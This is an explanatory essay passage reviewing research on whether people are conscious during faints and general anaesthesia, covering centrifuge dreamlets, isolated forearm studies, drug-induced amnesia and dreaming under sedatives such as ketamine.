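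### When the experience occurs

Whinnery places dreamlets near the end of unconsciousness because some seem to include the body's jerks, which in the centrifuge came just before people recovered. People whose heads jerked against the headrest reported dreaming that they were riding bumper cars. A man whose arms jerked dreamt that he was fishing and pulling back on the rod to set the hook. In another dreamlet, which accompanied jerking limbs, the dreamer floundered in water and nearly drowned.

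If the jerks shaped these dreamlets as they happened, the dreamlets were under way in the last four seconds or so, when blood was returning to the brain. They would then be part of waking up, and people might have experienced nothing while their brains had the least blood. Consistent with this, a third of the students who hallucinated in Lempert and colleagues' study said their hallucinations faded as they regained consciousness, and the man in the grocery store heard the horn before he could move.

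Research on memory also makes it less likely that dreamlets form at the start. In centrifuge experiments that Whinnery describes, trained people tracked a target in simulated combat until they lost consciousness. Their last memory was generally from before they stopped tracking. They had kept seeing and responding for a short time without remembering it, so they would probably also have forgotten a dream that began then.

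Whinnery concludes that memory returns before consciousness, but he effectively uses "consciousness" to mean the ability to respond. A person having a dreamlet is already conscious, but disconnected from some or all of their surroundings.

The jerks are weaker evidence than the examples suggest. Whinnery does not say how many dreamlets matched a person's movements, and among hundreds some would match by chance. *Recovery from Gz-Induced Loss of Consciousness* (Forster and Whinnery, 1988), an earlier and smaller study, collected five dreams from 14 episodes in eight volunteers. Six of the volunteers jerked visibly, but their dreams contained no sign of it. The volunteers had to complete a set of tasks before describing their dreams, which delayed the reports by about six minutes. Forster and Whinnery could not determine whether the dreams occurred as people lost consciousness or as they regained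 it.

The timing of the jerks also differs between centrifuges and ordinary faints. The students in Lempert and colleagues' study began to jerk 2.6 seconds after they started to fall and continued for 6.6 seconds, so they typically stopped about three seconds before they could speak. A dream that included those jerks would be evidence that the dream occurred in the middle of the faint rather than at the end.

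The experience might also span the whole gap, with a dream that begins soon after the person becomes unresponsive, incorporates the jerks when they come, and continues until the person wakes. The students placed their hallucinations in the period when they were unconscious, but anyone who remembers a scene between falling and waking would do the same, whether it lasted ten seconds or one. In a deep faint, the dream would also have to continue while the EEG was flat, or stop and resume afterwards. Martial and colleagues' recordings do not settle this, because the analysis averaged brain activity over each episode instead of following it second by second.

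Longer episodes produce more dreamlets, but this does not settle when the dreamlets occur either. Longer unconsciousness might leave more time to dream, or a brain that has gone without blood for longer might recover more slowly, leaving more time to dream while half awake.

Alternatively, people may compose the dreamlet on waking. They come round confused, with twitching muscles, narrowed sight and a horn sounding. The brain might combine these sensations with old memories and store the result as something that has already happened, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested for dreams in general. Whinnery comes close to this view when he describes the nervous system as having to assemble fragments from different stages of recovery, almost instantly, into an experience that "makes sense". The confabulating pilots show that people who have just come round invent accounts to fill a gap.

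However, the students who felt their hallucinations fade as the room returned were describing something still happening as they woke. If a person experiences a story as it forms during those seconds, this is hardly different from Whinnery's account. The real disagreement is whether the man with the fishing rod felt himself pulling on it at the time or only woke with a memory of having done so, and his report would be the same in either case.

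The evidence somewhat favours the view that at least some dreamlets occur in the last few seconds of the faint. Researchers could test this better by playing a different sound at each stage of the faint and seeing which ones appeared in people's dreamlets. If early sounds appeared, the brain must have registered them while the person was unresponsive. If only late sounds appeared, this would support Whinnery's view, although people might also have heard the early ones and forgotten them.

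The timing of near-death experiences is also unclear, according to Martial, who told Nautilus that she suspects they occur just before or just after the heart stops.

### Why these experiences?

Whinnery's explanation relies on little beyond the known effects of losing blood flow. He thinks tunnel vision may return briefly during recovery and appear in a dreamlet as coming out of darkness into light. A brain that briefly receives no sensation from the body and cannot move it might produce a feeling of floating or of being outside the body. His account explains single features better than whole scenes, such as a reunion with one's family in Michigan. Researchers have also objected that the tunnels and lights in near-death experiences are usually more elaborate than a loss of side vision.

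Lempert and colleagues suggest that lack of oxygen suppresses the neocortex, which makes up most of the brain's outer layer, and that this releases limbic areas from its control. Limbic areas are involved in emotion and memory, so their activity could explain feelings of peace and the appearance of familiar people. Some people with epilepsy in the inner part of the temporal lobe, which contains limbic structures, have seizures that begin with similar feelings of bliss or a sense that someone is present. But Lempert and colleagues based their idea on the resemblance to near-death experiences, not on observed limbic activity. They recorded the EEG of only a few students, with four active electrodes near the top of the head. Martial and colleagues later recorded more activity in the inner temporal lobe of high scorers, but also in several areas of their neocortex. This does not fit a simple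 picture of the neocortex shutting down and limbic areas taking over.

Another explanation is that parts of REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, intrude into waking. Muscles go limp during REM sleep, and some people occasionally wake still unable to move, which resembles the paralysis pilots describe. In three studies, people who reported near-death experiences were more likely to report such intrusions. These studies cannot show that one causes the other, since some people may be more inclined to notice and report unusual experiences of every kind.

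Forster and Whinnery found no rapid eye movements during most of the periods of unconsciousness, including three that produced dreams. Three volunteers showed something similar as they began to recover, but eye movements in a centrifuge are hard to interpret because spinning also makes the eyes flick from side to side. People can dream without REM sleep, so the absence of eye movements counts against REM intrusion but not against dreaming.

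Martial, Fritz and colleagues (2025), in *A neuroscientific model of near-death experiences*, combine several of these ideas in a model they call NEPTUNE. They built it for cardiac arrest, when the heart stops pumping blood. In the model, the brain runs short of oxygen and energy, carbon dioxide builds up and the brain becomes more acidic. Neurons then become easier to excite and release large amounts of signalling chemicals, each of which might contribute something to the experience:

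- Serotonin produces calm through one type of receptor, and visions through the 2A receptor that psychedelics activate.
- Endorphins and GABA, the brain's main inhibitory signal, add to the feeling of peace.
- Dopamine makes the experience feel intensely real.
- Noradrenaline, acetylcholine and glutamate help the brain to store a memory of it.

The model also includes REM intrusion and a person's tendency to dissociate, or feel detached from themselves and their surroundings. Martial and colleagues suggest the whole response may have evolved from the way some animals play dead when they cannot fight or flee.

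The chemical surge may be too slow to explain what people experience during a faint. Much of the evidence for it comes from rats being suffocated, in which noradrenaline rose six- to eightfold within 30 to 75 seconds and dopamine more than sevenfold within a minute. Most of the faints in the fainting experiments were over sooner. Smaller or faster changes may be enough, but nobody has measured these chemicals in a person who is fainting.

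UVA Health's *New Model Fails to Explain Near-Death Experiences, Scientists Say* sets out objections by Bruce Greyson, who devised the scale used in the fainting study, and Marieta Pehlivanova. They argue that hallucinations caused by brain disorders usually involve a single sense, whereas people in near-death experiences see, hear and touch. The fainting studies weaken this argument, because the students who heard voices or roaring during faints with an ordinary physical cause also saw things.

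Greyson and Pehlivanova make a better case about out-of-body experiences. The model is based partly on experiments in which electrical stimulation of the temporoparietal junction made patients feel outside their bodies. People in near-death experiences often see themselves from elsewhere or feel able to move around, but these patients did not. Martial and colleagues accept that no experiment has fully reproduced a near-death experience. They suggest that stimulating one small area does not produce the wider changes that occur when the whole brain is short of oxygen.

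Another critic, Birk Engmann, questioned the evolutionary part of the model because similar experiences occur when nobody is in danger. The volunteers who fainted onto a mat or a padded table are an example. Martial (2025), in *Reply to ‘Perils and pitfalls of near-death experience research’*, answers that going limp or feeling detached might have helped animals survive some encounters with predators, and that a reflex can persist where it has no use. This is possible, but it makes the evolutionary claim hard to test, because the experience could then occur with or without a threat.

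## Can a person be conscious under anaesthesia and remember nothing?

Anaesthesia, unlike a faint, lasts long enough for someone to test whether the person responds. Some patients squeeze a hand on command while everyone in the room thinks they are unconscious, and afterwards they usually remember nothing. Whether they were conscious depends on whether squeezing a hand on command shows consciousness, and on whether an anaesthetic can block the memory of an experience without preventing the experience.

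### The isolated forearm technique

For many operations the anaesthetist gives a muscle relaxant, which paralyses the patient and with it almost every means of showing that they are awake. Michael Tunstall, an obstetric anaesthetist, described a way round this in 1977. He devised it for caesarean sections, where anaesthetists kept doses low to protect the baby. The procedure has changed little since:

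1. The anaesthetist gives the anaesthetic, and the patient stops responding.
2. The anaesthetist inflates a cuff around one upper arm until its pressure exceeds the patient's peak blood pressure, so no blood enters the forearm.
3. The anaesthetist injects the muscle relaxant, which reaches the rest of the body but not that forearm.
4. Someone holds the patient's free hand and gives a command. Veeva's *ConsCIOUS-2 study of the isolated forearm technique*, a trial registration, gives a typical wording: "Mrs. Jones, if you can hear me, squeeze my hand".
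5. If the patient squeezes, the researcher may ask for another squeeze to signal pain. The anaesthetist then gives more anaesthetic.

The cuff can come off once little relaxant is left in the blood, and a nerve stimulator shows whether the hand still works. Tunstall once kept a woman largely awake but paralysed and "conversed" with her through her hand throughout an operation. Pandit (2025), in *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*, doubts that anyone would now think this wise or even ethical.

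*Isolated forearm technique*, a 2018 review of 22 studies by Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues, counted a movement as a response if it followed an instruction or if it was unprompted but showed a wish to communicate. Twitches and reflexes were excluded. A patient who hears the command but whose arm is too weak to squeeze counts as unresponsive, so the technique can miss people who are awake.

### How often patients respond

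Robert Sanders, whose framework separates responsiveness, connectedness and consciousness, led the first large study of routine practice. *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (Sanders, Gaskell and colleagues, 2017) reports tests on 260 adults at six sites, just after the anaesthetist had passed a breathing tube into the windpipe. Twelve patients (4.6%) responded with a squeeze, and five of them squeezed again to signal pain. Responders were younger, averaging 39 years against 51 for the others. None of the 253 patients questioned after surgery remembered anything of the operation. The true rate of responding may be higher, because the researchers left out unclear responses and did not test patients during the rest of the operation.

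Lennertz and colleagues studied 338 patients aged 18 to 40 because younger patients had responded more often (*Connected consciousness after tracheal intubation in young adults*, 2023). After intubation, 37 patients (11%) responded, with a higher rate among women (13%) than men (6%). Nearly half of the responders signalled pain (The New Daily, *One out of ten patients respond to commands under general anaesthetic*, 2022). Nobody remembered the commands (University of Sydney, *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation*, 2022).

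Both studies followed hospitals' usual practice instead of prescribing one set of drugs. Anaesthetists commonly start with an injection and then keep the patient under with a gas or a continuous infusion. The injected dose soon begins to wear off, so a delay before the next drug can leave the patient lightly anaesthetised when the breathing tube goes in. The results fit this explanation. In Sanders and colleagues' study, among patients not kept under by infusion alone, the odds of responding were about a fifth as high for those who breathed anaesthetic gas before intubation as for those who didn't. Lennertz and colleagues found that giving anaesthetic continuously around intubation cut the odds by more than half. Amy Gaskell, who worked on both studies, said in Medical Xpress' *During general anesthesia, one in ten people* (2022) that practice around intubation varied considerably, which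 might explain some of the responses.

In Linassi and colleagues' review, a much higher proportion of patients responded at some point, 393 of 1,131 (34.8%). This is not the rate for a typical modern operation. The average combines studies that differed greatly in who the patients were and how anaesthetists treated them, with results ranging from none of 68 patients in one study to all 12 in another.

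Caesarean sections account for much of the total. Across the studies in the review's table, 202 of 385 caesarean patients responded (52%), compared with 191 of 746 others (26%). All but one of the caesarean studies date from 1995 or earlier, so they may not reflect current practice. Many studies also repeated the commands during surgery, which gave patients more chances to respond than a single test after intubation. The review includes Sanders and colleagues' cohort, which supplies nearly a quarter of the patients. Without it, the overall response rate would be 44%.

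Younger patients and those who had no sedative before the operation were more likely to respond during surgery. Unexpectedly, patients whose anaesthetist used an EEG monitor to set the dose were also more likely to respond. But the studies that used monitors often aimed for the lightest anaesthesia that the monitor's guidelines allowed, or lighter, so their higher response rate probably reflects low doses rather than an effect of monitoring itself.

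### How often patients remember

Anaesthetists usually define accidental awareness as an unintended experience during general anaesthesia that the patient later recalls. This excludes patients who squeezed a hand while under anaesthesia but later forgot doing so.

Researchers often use the Brice interview to find patients who do remember being aware. The World Federation of Societies of Anaesthesiologists lists its five questions, which cover the last thing the patient remembers before going to sleep, the first thing on waking, any dreams or other experiences in between, and the worst and next worst things about the operation. The early questions let patients describe a memory without first deciding that they were awake. Some patients realise only days or weeks later that they were aware, so researchers may repeat the interview. For *Incidence, Associated Factors, and Behavioral Consequences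 of Intraoperative Awareness and Dreams* (2024), Al Jabri, Burad and Al Moosa interviewed 300 patients in Oman in the recovery room, after a week and after a month, and found awareness in one (0.3%).

The UK's fifth National Audit Project (NAP5) collected reports of awareness during general anaesthesia that patients had volunteered. According to WFSA, it found one report for every 19,000 general anaesthetics, but one for every 670 caesareans under general anaesthesia.

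| Method | Patients | Share who responded or remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Commands at various points, 22 studies | 1,131 | 1 in 3 responded |
| Command after intubation, ages 18–40 | 338 | 1 in 9 responded |
| Command after intubation, all adults | 260 | 1 in 22 responded |
| Interviews after surgery | Many studies | 1 or 2 in 1,000 remembered |
| Routine bedside visits within a day | 61,436 | 1 in 3,800 remembered |
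| Patients' own reports (NAP5) | National audit | 1 in 19,000 remembered |

The bedside visits come from *Inhalation of volatile anesthetics via a laryngeal mask*. In that study, 19 patients said they had been aware, and a committee accepted 16 of their accounts. One woman had heard people talking for a few seconds and tried to bite the breathing tube.

The three lower rates differ partly because some come from interviewing patients and others from relying on patients to come forward. An interviewer finds people with faint or harmless memories that they would never have reported without being asked. A spontaneous report also has to reach someone who records it. But an interview may turn up dreams, or memories of the recovery room, that resemble awareness, so the higher rate is not necessarily more accurate.

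Sanders and colleagues questioned nearly all their patients and found no memories, so differences in questioning cannot explain the much larger gap between how many patients respond and how many remember. Their study and Lennertz and colleagues' together had 49 responders. Even if none of the 49 remembered, the true share of responders who remember could be as high as about 6%.

Some responders in the older studies evidently did remember. In the older studies from Linassi and colleagues' review that also checked memory, 203 patients responded, and 30 of the 485 tested recalled something. Five of those 30 come from the study in which none of the 68 patients responded, and its title reports an "absence of memory", so the five may be a mistake. Excluding them, about one responder in eight remembered, assuming that everyone who remembered had also responded.

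### What a hand squeeze shows

A squeeze on command appears to be a sign of connected consciousness, and the answers about pain support this. A patient who squeezed at the sound of any voice would have signalled pain every time, but more than half of the responders did not. Some of them may have lost the ability to respond before the second question.

Lennertz and colleagues tested understanding directly by giving patients both a command and a nonsense statement. Thirteen patients moved only after the command and four only after the nonsense statement, a barely significant difference (p = 0.049). The movements of those four patients show that some apparent responses are chance movements or reactions to a voice. Counting every such movement as evidence of consciousness would exaggerate how often patients are conscious under anaesthesia.

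Jaideep Pandit, an Oxford anaesthetist and the first author of NAP5's main summary, doubts that responders are awake in the ordinary sense. In forearm studies, patients move their fingers when asked but do not try to attract attention, even though a surgeon may be cutting into them. A fully awake person with one working hand would surely use it to do so. About 11% make jerky movements, but these do not always coincide with painful moments. Pandit calls this in-between state dysanaesthesia, in which patients can take in and carry out a command but do not act on what the surgery is doing to them.

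There are more ordinary reasons why a conscious patient might lie still. Opioids may have removed the pain or made it bearable. Sedated people often do little unless someone prompts them. Researchers had also told many of these patients beforehand to expect commands, so they may have thought they were supposed to wait for one. The lack of spontaneous movement shows that the patients lacked initiative or a reason to act, but it is little evidence about whether they felt anything.

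Pandit's second observation is harder to explain. Patients with only one working arm sometimes move it on command, but nobody has reported this in lightly anaesthetised patients who have had no muscle relaxant, although they can move freely and may do so during surgery. In two studies with 300 such patients, none moved to command. In the first, researchers repeated the command every two minutes to 100 people having urological surgery, and 24 moved during the operation, but never in response.

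To account for this, Pandit turns to a theory by the neuroanatomist Ray Guillery. When lower parts of the brain order a movement, they send the cortex a copy of the order, called an *efference copy*. Sensations from the moving limb then return to the cortex, which can compare them with the order. If they match, the cortex need do nothing further. If they do not, it becomes more aroused in order to correct the problem. Pandit applies this to three situations under light anaesthesia:

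- **No muscle relaxant.** The surgeon's cut triggers an order to move, the limb jerks, and the sensations match the order. The cortex stays quiet, so the patient does not take in commands.
- **Complete paralysis.** The same order produces no movement anywhere. The mismatch arouses the cortex, which sends stronger orders that also fail, and the patient may wake in distress.
- **One free forearm.** Most of the body cannot move, so the cortex becomes aroused enough to understand a command. Squeezing the hand then produces a match, which stops the arousal from rising further.

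NAP5 offers some support: it found one report of awareness for every 8,000 anaesthetics with a muscle relaxant and one for every 136,000 without. Only patients who had received a relaxant suffered psychological trauma, and they found being unable to move more distressing than pain. But a simpler explanation for much of this is that patients who can move will alert the anaesthetist when they start to wake, and the anaesthetist will give them more drug. Paralysed patients can't do this, so they may stay awake long enough to form a lasting memory.

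The comparison between patients with and without relaxants is also uneven. Sanders and colleagues tested people just after intubation, which is intensely stimulating. The 100 urology patients had an airway device that sits above the windpipe, and they heard commands throughout the operation. If 4.6% of the 300 unparalysed patients had been able to respond, about 14 should have done so, and it is extremely unlikely that none would respond by chance. The groups therefore probably do differ, but the cause might be the stimulation, the drugs or the timing. A fair test would give two groups the same anaesthetic and stimulation, but give only one group a relaxant.

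Pandit accepts that someone could call his account a "theory of convenience", because he fitted it to known results and it yields no clear prediction. He also says that a single report of the two groups behaving alike might undermine it. Pryor and Veselis (2017) titled their editorial on Sanders and colleagues' study, published alongside it, *Isolated Forearm Test: Replicated, Relevant, and Unexplained*, and that description still seems fair.

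Even if dysanaesthesia is real, these patients may still feel something. Pandit describes patterns of movement and deliberately takes no position on whether the movements are voluntary or a sign of consciousness. A patient's experience could be narrow and passive, with no plan and little sense of what is happening, and still include pain. The responders who distinguished a command from nonsense, or answered a question about pain, were probably conscious in at least this limited way.

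### Clear thinking without lasting memory

If responders were conscious, something must have stopped them from remembering. Midazolam, a benzodiazepine that anaesthetists often give as a sedative before or during a procedure, can do this. It causes anterograde amnesia, which means people cannot form lasting memories of what happens after they take it. In a 1993 study by Ian Russell, included in Linassi and colleagues' review, 32 patients had major gynaecological surgery under midazolam and the opioid alfentanil. Twenty-three responded to commands, but only three remembered anything. Russell suggested that the combination produced "general amnesia" rather than general anaesthesia.

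In *My hour of memoryless lucidity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Eric Neyman (2024) describes a milder version of this state from the patient's side. He had dental surgery under midazolam, propofol, fentanyl and ketamine. For about an hour afterwards he talked with his girlfriend, who later told him what he had said. He repeated the same questions roughly every two minutes, such as how the surgery had gone and whether his drip was still in.

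Five minutes into the hour, he asked her for two numbers to multiply so he could check his own mind, and she gave him 27 and 69. He worked out 27 times 70 and subtracted 27, though he had to keep asking her what the numbers were. Later she read out the seven letters of that day's *New York Times* Spelling Bee, a word puzzle. Holding the letters in his head, he took about 30 seconds to find the word that uses all seven, which was average for him. At home a couple of hours later, he could recall only two of the letters. When she gave him all seven again, he took two minutes to find the word.

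Neyman says he had almost no short-term memory, but he could hold seven letters in mind and follow several steps of arithmetic. His difficulty was keeping information for more than a few minutes. He concludes that his thinking was otherwise unimpaired, but one puzzle and one sum are too little evidence for that. He would have had almost nothing to report about the experience if he had been alone. The case does show that a person can reason, converse and wonder about their own mental state while remembering very little of the experience afterwards.

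One reader drew the opposite conclusion from a similar procedure. He vaguely remembered telling his doctor that he was talking coherently without being conscious, as if on autopilot. But when he wrote this down, the conversation seemed to him like a half-remembered dream, and a weak memory can make an experience seem dimmer than it was. Neyman writes that he was unconscious during the surgery itself. He may well have been, but his having no memory of it is poor evidence, since he also remembered little of the hour that followed.

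Researchers have also deliberately separated experience from memory in a small pilot study. *Co-administration of midazolam and psilocybin*, by Banks, Dunne and Hutson, describes eight people who took both drugs and had a conscious psychedelic experience, but later remembered it less well. Those who remembered it less well also tended to find it less significant. How much midazolam changed the experience itself cannot be determined from so few people without a comparison group.

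### How a drug can block memory but not wakefulness

Experiments on mice show that at least one anaesthetic impairs memory by a different mechanism from the one that causes drowsiness, so amnesia under anaesthesia may not be just an effect of being very drowsy.

Etomidate, an injected anaesthetic, strengthens the inhibitory effect of GABA on GABA-A receptors. The protein subunits that make up these receptors vary across the brain. Receptors containing the α5 subunit are most common in the hippocampus, which the brain needs to store memories of events. *Control of contextual memory through interneuronal α5-GABAA receptors* notes that etomidate blocks memory by acting on these receptors, even at doses too low to anaesthetise.

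Researchers established the role of α5 by breeding mice without it. In normal mice, etomidate weakened long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of connections between neurons that probably helps to store memories. It also made the mice worse at learning where to find a hidden platform in a pool of water and which surroundings to associate with a shock. In mice without α5, etomidate had none of these effects, as *Mapping the contribution of β3-containing GABAA receptors* describes. But it sedated them as much as it did normal mice. They still lost their balance on a turning rod and, at higher doses, could not roll back onto their feet. In another experiment, a drug that inhibits α5 receptors prevented etomidate from impairing memory in normal mice.

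Sedation and amnesia depend on partly different receptors, so a dose could be enough for one but not the other. A patient whose anaesthetic is wearing off might regain the ability to follow a command before the hippocampus can store what happens.

Midazolam probably causes amnesia through a different mechanism from etomidate. *Benzodiazepine-induced anterograde amnesia*, a review, reports that removing α5 did not prevent benzodiazepines from causing amnesia in mice, and that receptors containing a different subunit, α1, may be responsible. Benzodiazepines and etomidate also attach to different parts of the receptor. So we can't assume that the etomidate findings apply to patients given midazolam, or to the mixtures of drugs that most patients receive.

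### Memories that patients cannot recall

Some patients may have implicit memory of what they heard under anaesthesia, meaning that it affects what they later say or do although they cannot consciously recall it. To test for this, researchers play words to patients during anaesthesia. Afterwards they might give patients the first few letters of a word and ask for the first completion that comes to mind, or ask for examples of a category such as fruit. If patients produce the words they heard more often than words they did not hear, they must have retained some trace of them.

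Linassi, Obert and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit Memory and Anesthesia*, combined 61 studies of 3,906 patients, divided into 119 groups. Researchers found implicit memory in 43 groups (36%). A group could count as positive when only some of its members had such memories, so this does not mean that 36% of patients had them. A few groups would also be positive by chance.

Implicit memory appeared in 42 of 103 groups under general anaesthesia but in only one of 16 under deep sedation, even though general anaesthesia should suppress more. However, patients under general anaesthesia usually had muscle relaxants, which let anaesthetists use less of the drugs that suppress consciousness. Many were also having surgery, and the stress of surgery may strengthen memories. Patients who had taken a benzodiazepine beforehand were less likely to show implicit memory, so the drug may suppress implicit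 memories as well as those people can describe.

A positive test shows that the brain processed the words well enough to leave a trace, but not that the patient experienced hearing them, because awake people can also be influenced by words that appear too briefly for them to notice. For this reason, Bonhomme and colleagues list implicit memory as possible after connected consciousness, disconnected consciousness and unconsciousness. Some of the patients with implicit memories may have been briefly awake and forgotten it, but to find out, the researchers would have needed to ask for a hand squeeze when they played each word. A negative test does not rule out consciousness, because a patient could have answered commands throughout the operation and kept no trace that a word puzzle would reveal.

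## What do people experience when anaesthetic drugs cut them off from the world?

A patient who does not hear the surgeon may still be dreaming. To find out, researchers have to wake the patient or wait for them to wake, and then ask. Two Americans who breathed anaesthetic gases wrote some of the earliest detailed accounts of the effects.

### Revelations on laughing gas

In his foreword to *Pluriverse* (Blood, 1920), Benjamin Paul Blood says he had a revelation in 1860, when he needed an anaesthetic. In 1874 he privately printed a pamphlet about it. He believed that people coming round from nitrous oxide (laughing gas) or ether briefly glimpse the secret of existence but cannot put it into words. In a passage quoted in Mental Floss' *What were you up to, Benjamin Blood?*, he says the central lesson is that "sanity is not the basic quality of intelligence" but only a condition that varies.

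The pamphlet fascinated the philosopher and psychologist William James, who tried nitrous oxide himself. He described the experience in 1882, in a note to an essay attacking Hegel, the German philosopher who taught that opposites belong to a higher unity. On the gas, James became convinced that Hegel was right. Good and evil, life and death, and even sober and drunk seemed to merge, and he felt he was seeing the truth with perfect clarity. He wrote or dictated sheet after sheet of notes, which looked like "meaningless drivel" once he was sober. One line reads, "What's mistake but a kind of take?" If he kept inhaling until he felt sick, the rapture turned to horror.

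James concluded that the emotion had been overwhelming but the idea behind it was commonplace. Any two opposites have something in common, as hot and cold are both temperatures. His notes are good evidence that a person can feel profound understanding without having understood anything new. They are also better evidence than most accounts of anaesthesia, because he made them at the time. But James could still speak and write, and Blood's revelation came as he woke, so neither account shows what people experience while they are unresponsive.

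### Waking volunteers from sedation

Noreika and colleagues (2011) gave healthy volunteers increasing doses of one of four drugs until they stopped responding, then asked them afterwards what they had experienced. *Dreaming during anaesthesia* (Sikka, Hu and Heifets, 2026), a review of 157 studies, gives dream recall rates of 70% for xenon, 60% for sevoflurane and about 30% for propofol. The volunteers dreamed mostly about friends, holidays and beaches.

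Radek and colleagues (2018) interviewed volunteers after each of several awakenings. Recall was higher on dexmedetomidine (92.5%) than on propofol. But 22.6% also reported awareness of their surroundings, so some of the sedation may have been light.

Katja Valli and colleagues, from the same research group, describe a later experiment in more detail in *Subjective experiences during dexmedetomidine- or propofol-induced unresponsiveness and non-rapid eye movement sleep*. The 39 men heard sentences through headphones and squeezed one of two handles to show whether the last word made sense. The researchers raised the dose until a man responded to none of the sentences, then held it steady during a brain scan. They then tried to wake him by calling his name and gently nudging his shoulder. If he woke, they immediately asked whether he had dreamed, scanned him again, and interviewed him in full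 about seven and a half minutes after the first question. Then they left him alone on the same dose and repeated the procedure if he became unresponsive again. In a final round, they raised the dose by half and interviewed him after stopping the drug.

In 70% of the 76 interviews, the men described a specific experience. In another 9% they felt they had experienced something but could not say what, and in 21% they remembered nothing. The 53 reports of specific experiences contained three kinds of material:

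- 89% included the research setting, such as the scanner or the staff, which the men had seen or heard before they became unresponsive.
- 62% included dream-like scenes unrelated to the setting.
- 6% (three reports) included something that had happened during the session and that the man could not have expected.

Half the reports combined dream-like scenes with the research setting. One man reported that his girlfriend sat beside him on the scanner bed while they discussed their holiday plans. If only dream-like scenes count, the share of interviews in which people reported an experience falls from 70% to 43%.

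Most of the reports therefore included the surroundings, but usually in a form that memory could explain. Some cases are hard to classify, such as a man who reported hearing people move chairs next door and might have been either hearing the sound or remembering it. Valli and colleagues suspect there is no sharp line between being connected to the surroundings and disconnected from them.

The delay before the full interview also makes the 70% figure less certain. In 15 cases the men first said they had not dreamed, then described an experience of the research setting. They may not have thought of lying in a scanner as a dream, or the experience may have come during the second scan, after they had woken. In five other cases they first reported a dream but could not describe any of it a few minutes later.

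The researchers later woke the same men from non-REM sleep, and the men described a specific experience in 64% of those interviews, which was not significantly different from the rate after anaesthesia. *Foundations of Human Consciousness*, which covers the same volunteers, concludes that unresponsiveness "rarely denoted unconsciousness". That is too strong, because the men remembered nothing in a fifth of the interviews and may have been unconscious beforehand in those cases.

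### Why surgical patients report fewer dreams

In large surgical trials, only 3 to 8% of patients report dreams. In Al Jabri and colleagues' study in Oman, for example, 23 of 300 did. Sikka and colleagues think patients probably dream more often than this but forget. Dreams fade within minutes of waking, and surgical patients often wake in pain, in a noisy room, after a mixture of drugs. In two studies, patients questioned immediately after the breathing tube came out reported more dreams than those questioned later in the recovery room.

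Patients who report a dream on waking seem to go on remembering it. *Anesthetic dreaming, anesthesia awareness and patient satisfaction after deep sedation* followed 51 people who had breast surgery under propofol. Six reported a dream on waking, and all six still reported one a day, a month and six months later. Most forgetting may therefore happen before anyone asks, although describing a dream probably also helps people remember it.

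Early questioning cannot explain the whole gap between volunteers and surgical patients. Valli and colleagues cite studies in which 22 to 28% of patients interviewed immediately after general anaesthesia remembered dreams, far below the 70% in their own experiment. Surgical patients often receive anaesthetic gases, which tend to produce fewer dream reports than propofol does. Volunteers also know that the researchers are interested in what they experience.

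A team at Stanford University tried to raise the number of dreams that surgical patients report. Sikka, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility of a Multicomponent Protocol to Promote Dreaming during Surgical Anesthesia*, describe the five steps:

1. Tell the patient before surgery that they may dream.
2. Use propofol for the last part of the anaesthetic.
3. Use EEG to guide the patient's return to wakefulness.
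4. Leave the patient undisturbed for at least ten minutes before they wake.
5. Ask about dreams as soon as they wake.

| People questioned | When | Share reporting dreams |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical patients, all five steps followed (57) | On waking | 93% |
| All patients interviewed in the Stanford study (452) | On waking, in nearly all cases | 69% |
| Volunteers roused from sedation (76 interviews) | On waking, then in full minutes later | 70% (any specific experience) |
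| Surgical patients in earlier studies | Immediately after anaesthesia | 22–28% |
| Surgical patients in Oman (300) | In recovery, after a week and after a month | 8% |
| Patients in large surgical trials | Often later | 3–8% |

The Stanford study had no comparison group, so it cannot show which step mattered. Telling people they may dream could lead them to dream, to pay more attention to their dreams, or to call a vague impression a dream. In three earlier studies, patients reported more dreams if someone had suggested before surgery that they would be in a favourite place. Staff managed the ten quiet minutes in only 14% of cases, and those may have been simpler operations.

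The reports have some outside support. In *Bispectral Index Monitoring and Observer Rating Scale Correlate with Dreaming*, observers rated the faces of patients waking from propofol, and the patients who reported dreams looked happier. But propofol might make some people both cheerful on waking and more inclined to describe a pleasant dream.

### Ketamine

Ketamine makes people feel detached at low doses, and at anaesthetic doses they may have vivid experiences while unresponsive. In an experiment in Liège, researchers made 18 volunteers deeply unresponsive with propofol, xenon or ketamine, six on each drug. After recovering, all six who had received ketamine described dreams. None of the others did, though one person on xenon reported a vague impression. Under ketamine, but not the other two drugs, the brain's response to a magnetic pulse stayed as complex as in waking.

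*Emergent multiscale organisation of neural dynamics fragments in anaesthesia* reproduces one of the ketamine reports. The volunteer describes falling backwards into space, then discussing an abstract problem with acquaintances in a futuristic vessel. They concluded that everything they had believed was wrong. Later they saw a giant white sphere and looked for a solution using a technology that did not yet exist. James felt a similar sense of revelation on nitrous oxide, but he could check his against notes.

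Surgical patients also report more dreams with ketamine than with other drugs. Sikka and colleagues found that every study in which 65% or more of adult patients recalled dreams used ketamine or a closely related drug. Patients described flying, intense colours, distorted time, leaving their bodies and death. Dreams under propofol and dexmedetomidine are usually simpler and less strange. Many patients enjoyed their ketamine dreams, but nightmares seemed more common than with other drugs. Patients who had unpleasant dreams were less willing to have the same anaesthetic again.

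It is especially hard to tell when a ketamine experience occurred. Chauhan and Khan treat recovery from ketamine as a distinct phase, in which people may dream and hallucinate. In *Decreased Thalamic Activity Is a Correlate for Disconnectedness during Anesthesia*, researchers could not immediately interview any volunteers who became unresponsive on S-ketamine, one of the drug's two mirror-image forms, because its effects lasted too long. As the drug clears, its concentration passes back through the range that makes people feel detached. Someone who remembers floating outside their body may have felt this while unresponsive or while coming round.

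### Do the dreams occur only as the drug wears off?

The same doubt applies to other drugs. *Disruption of thalamic functional connectivity is a neural correlate of dexmedetomidine-induced unconsciousness* (2014) objects that Noreika and colleagues raised the dose gradually and did not establish how long their volunteers were only lightly sedated, so the experiences might have occurred when the brain contained very little of the drug. The paper also cites evidence that surgical patients probably dream as they wake up.

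Valli and colleagues' experiment answers part of this objection. In the first two rounds the drug was not wearing off, because the researchers kept the infusion at the same rate while they woke the men. Even so, the men described a specific experience in 31 of the 45 interviews (69%). In the second round the men became unresponsive again without any increase in dose, and they described one in 9 of 16 interviews. The concentration of drug in the men's blood did not predict whether they remembered an experience.

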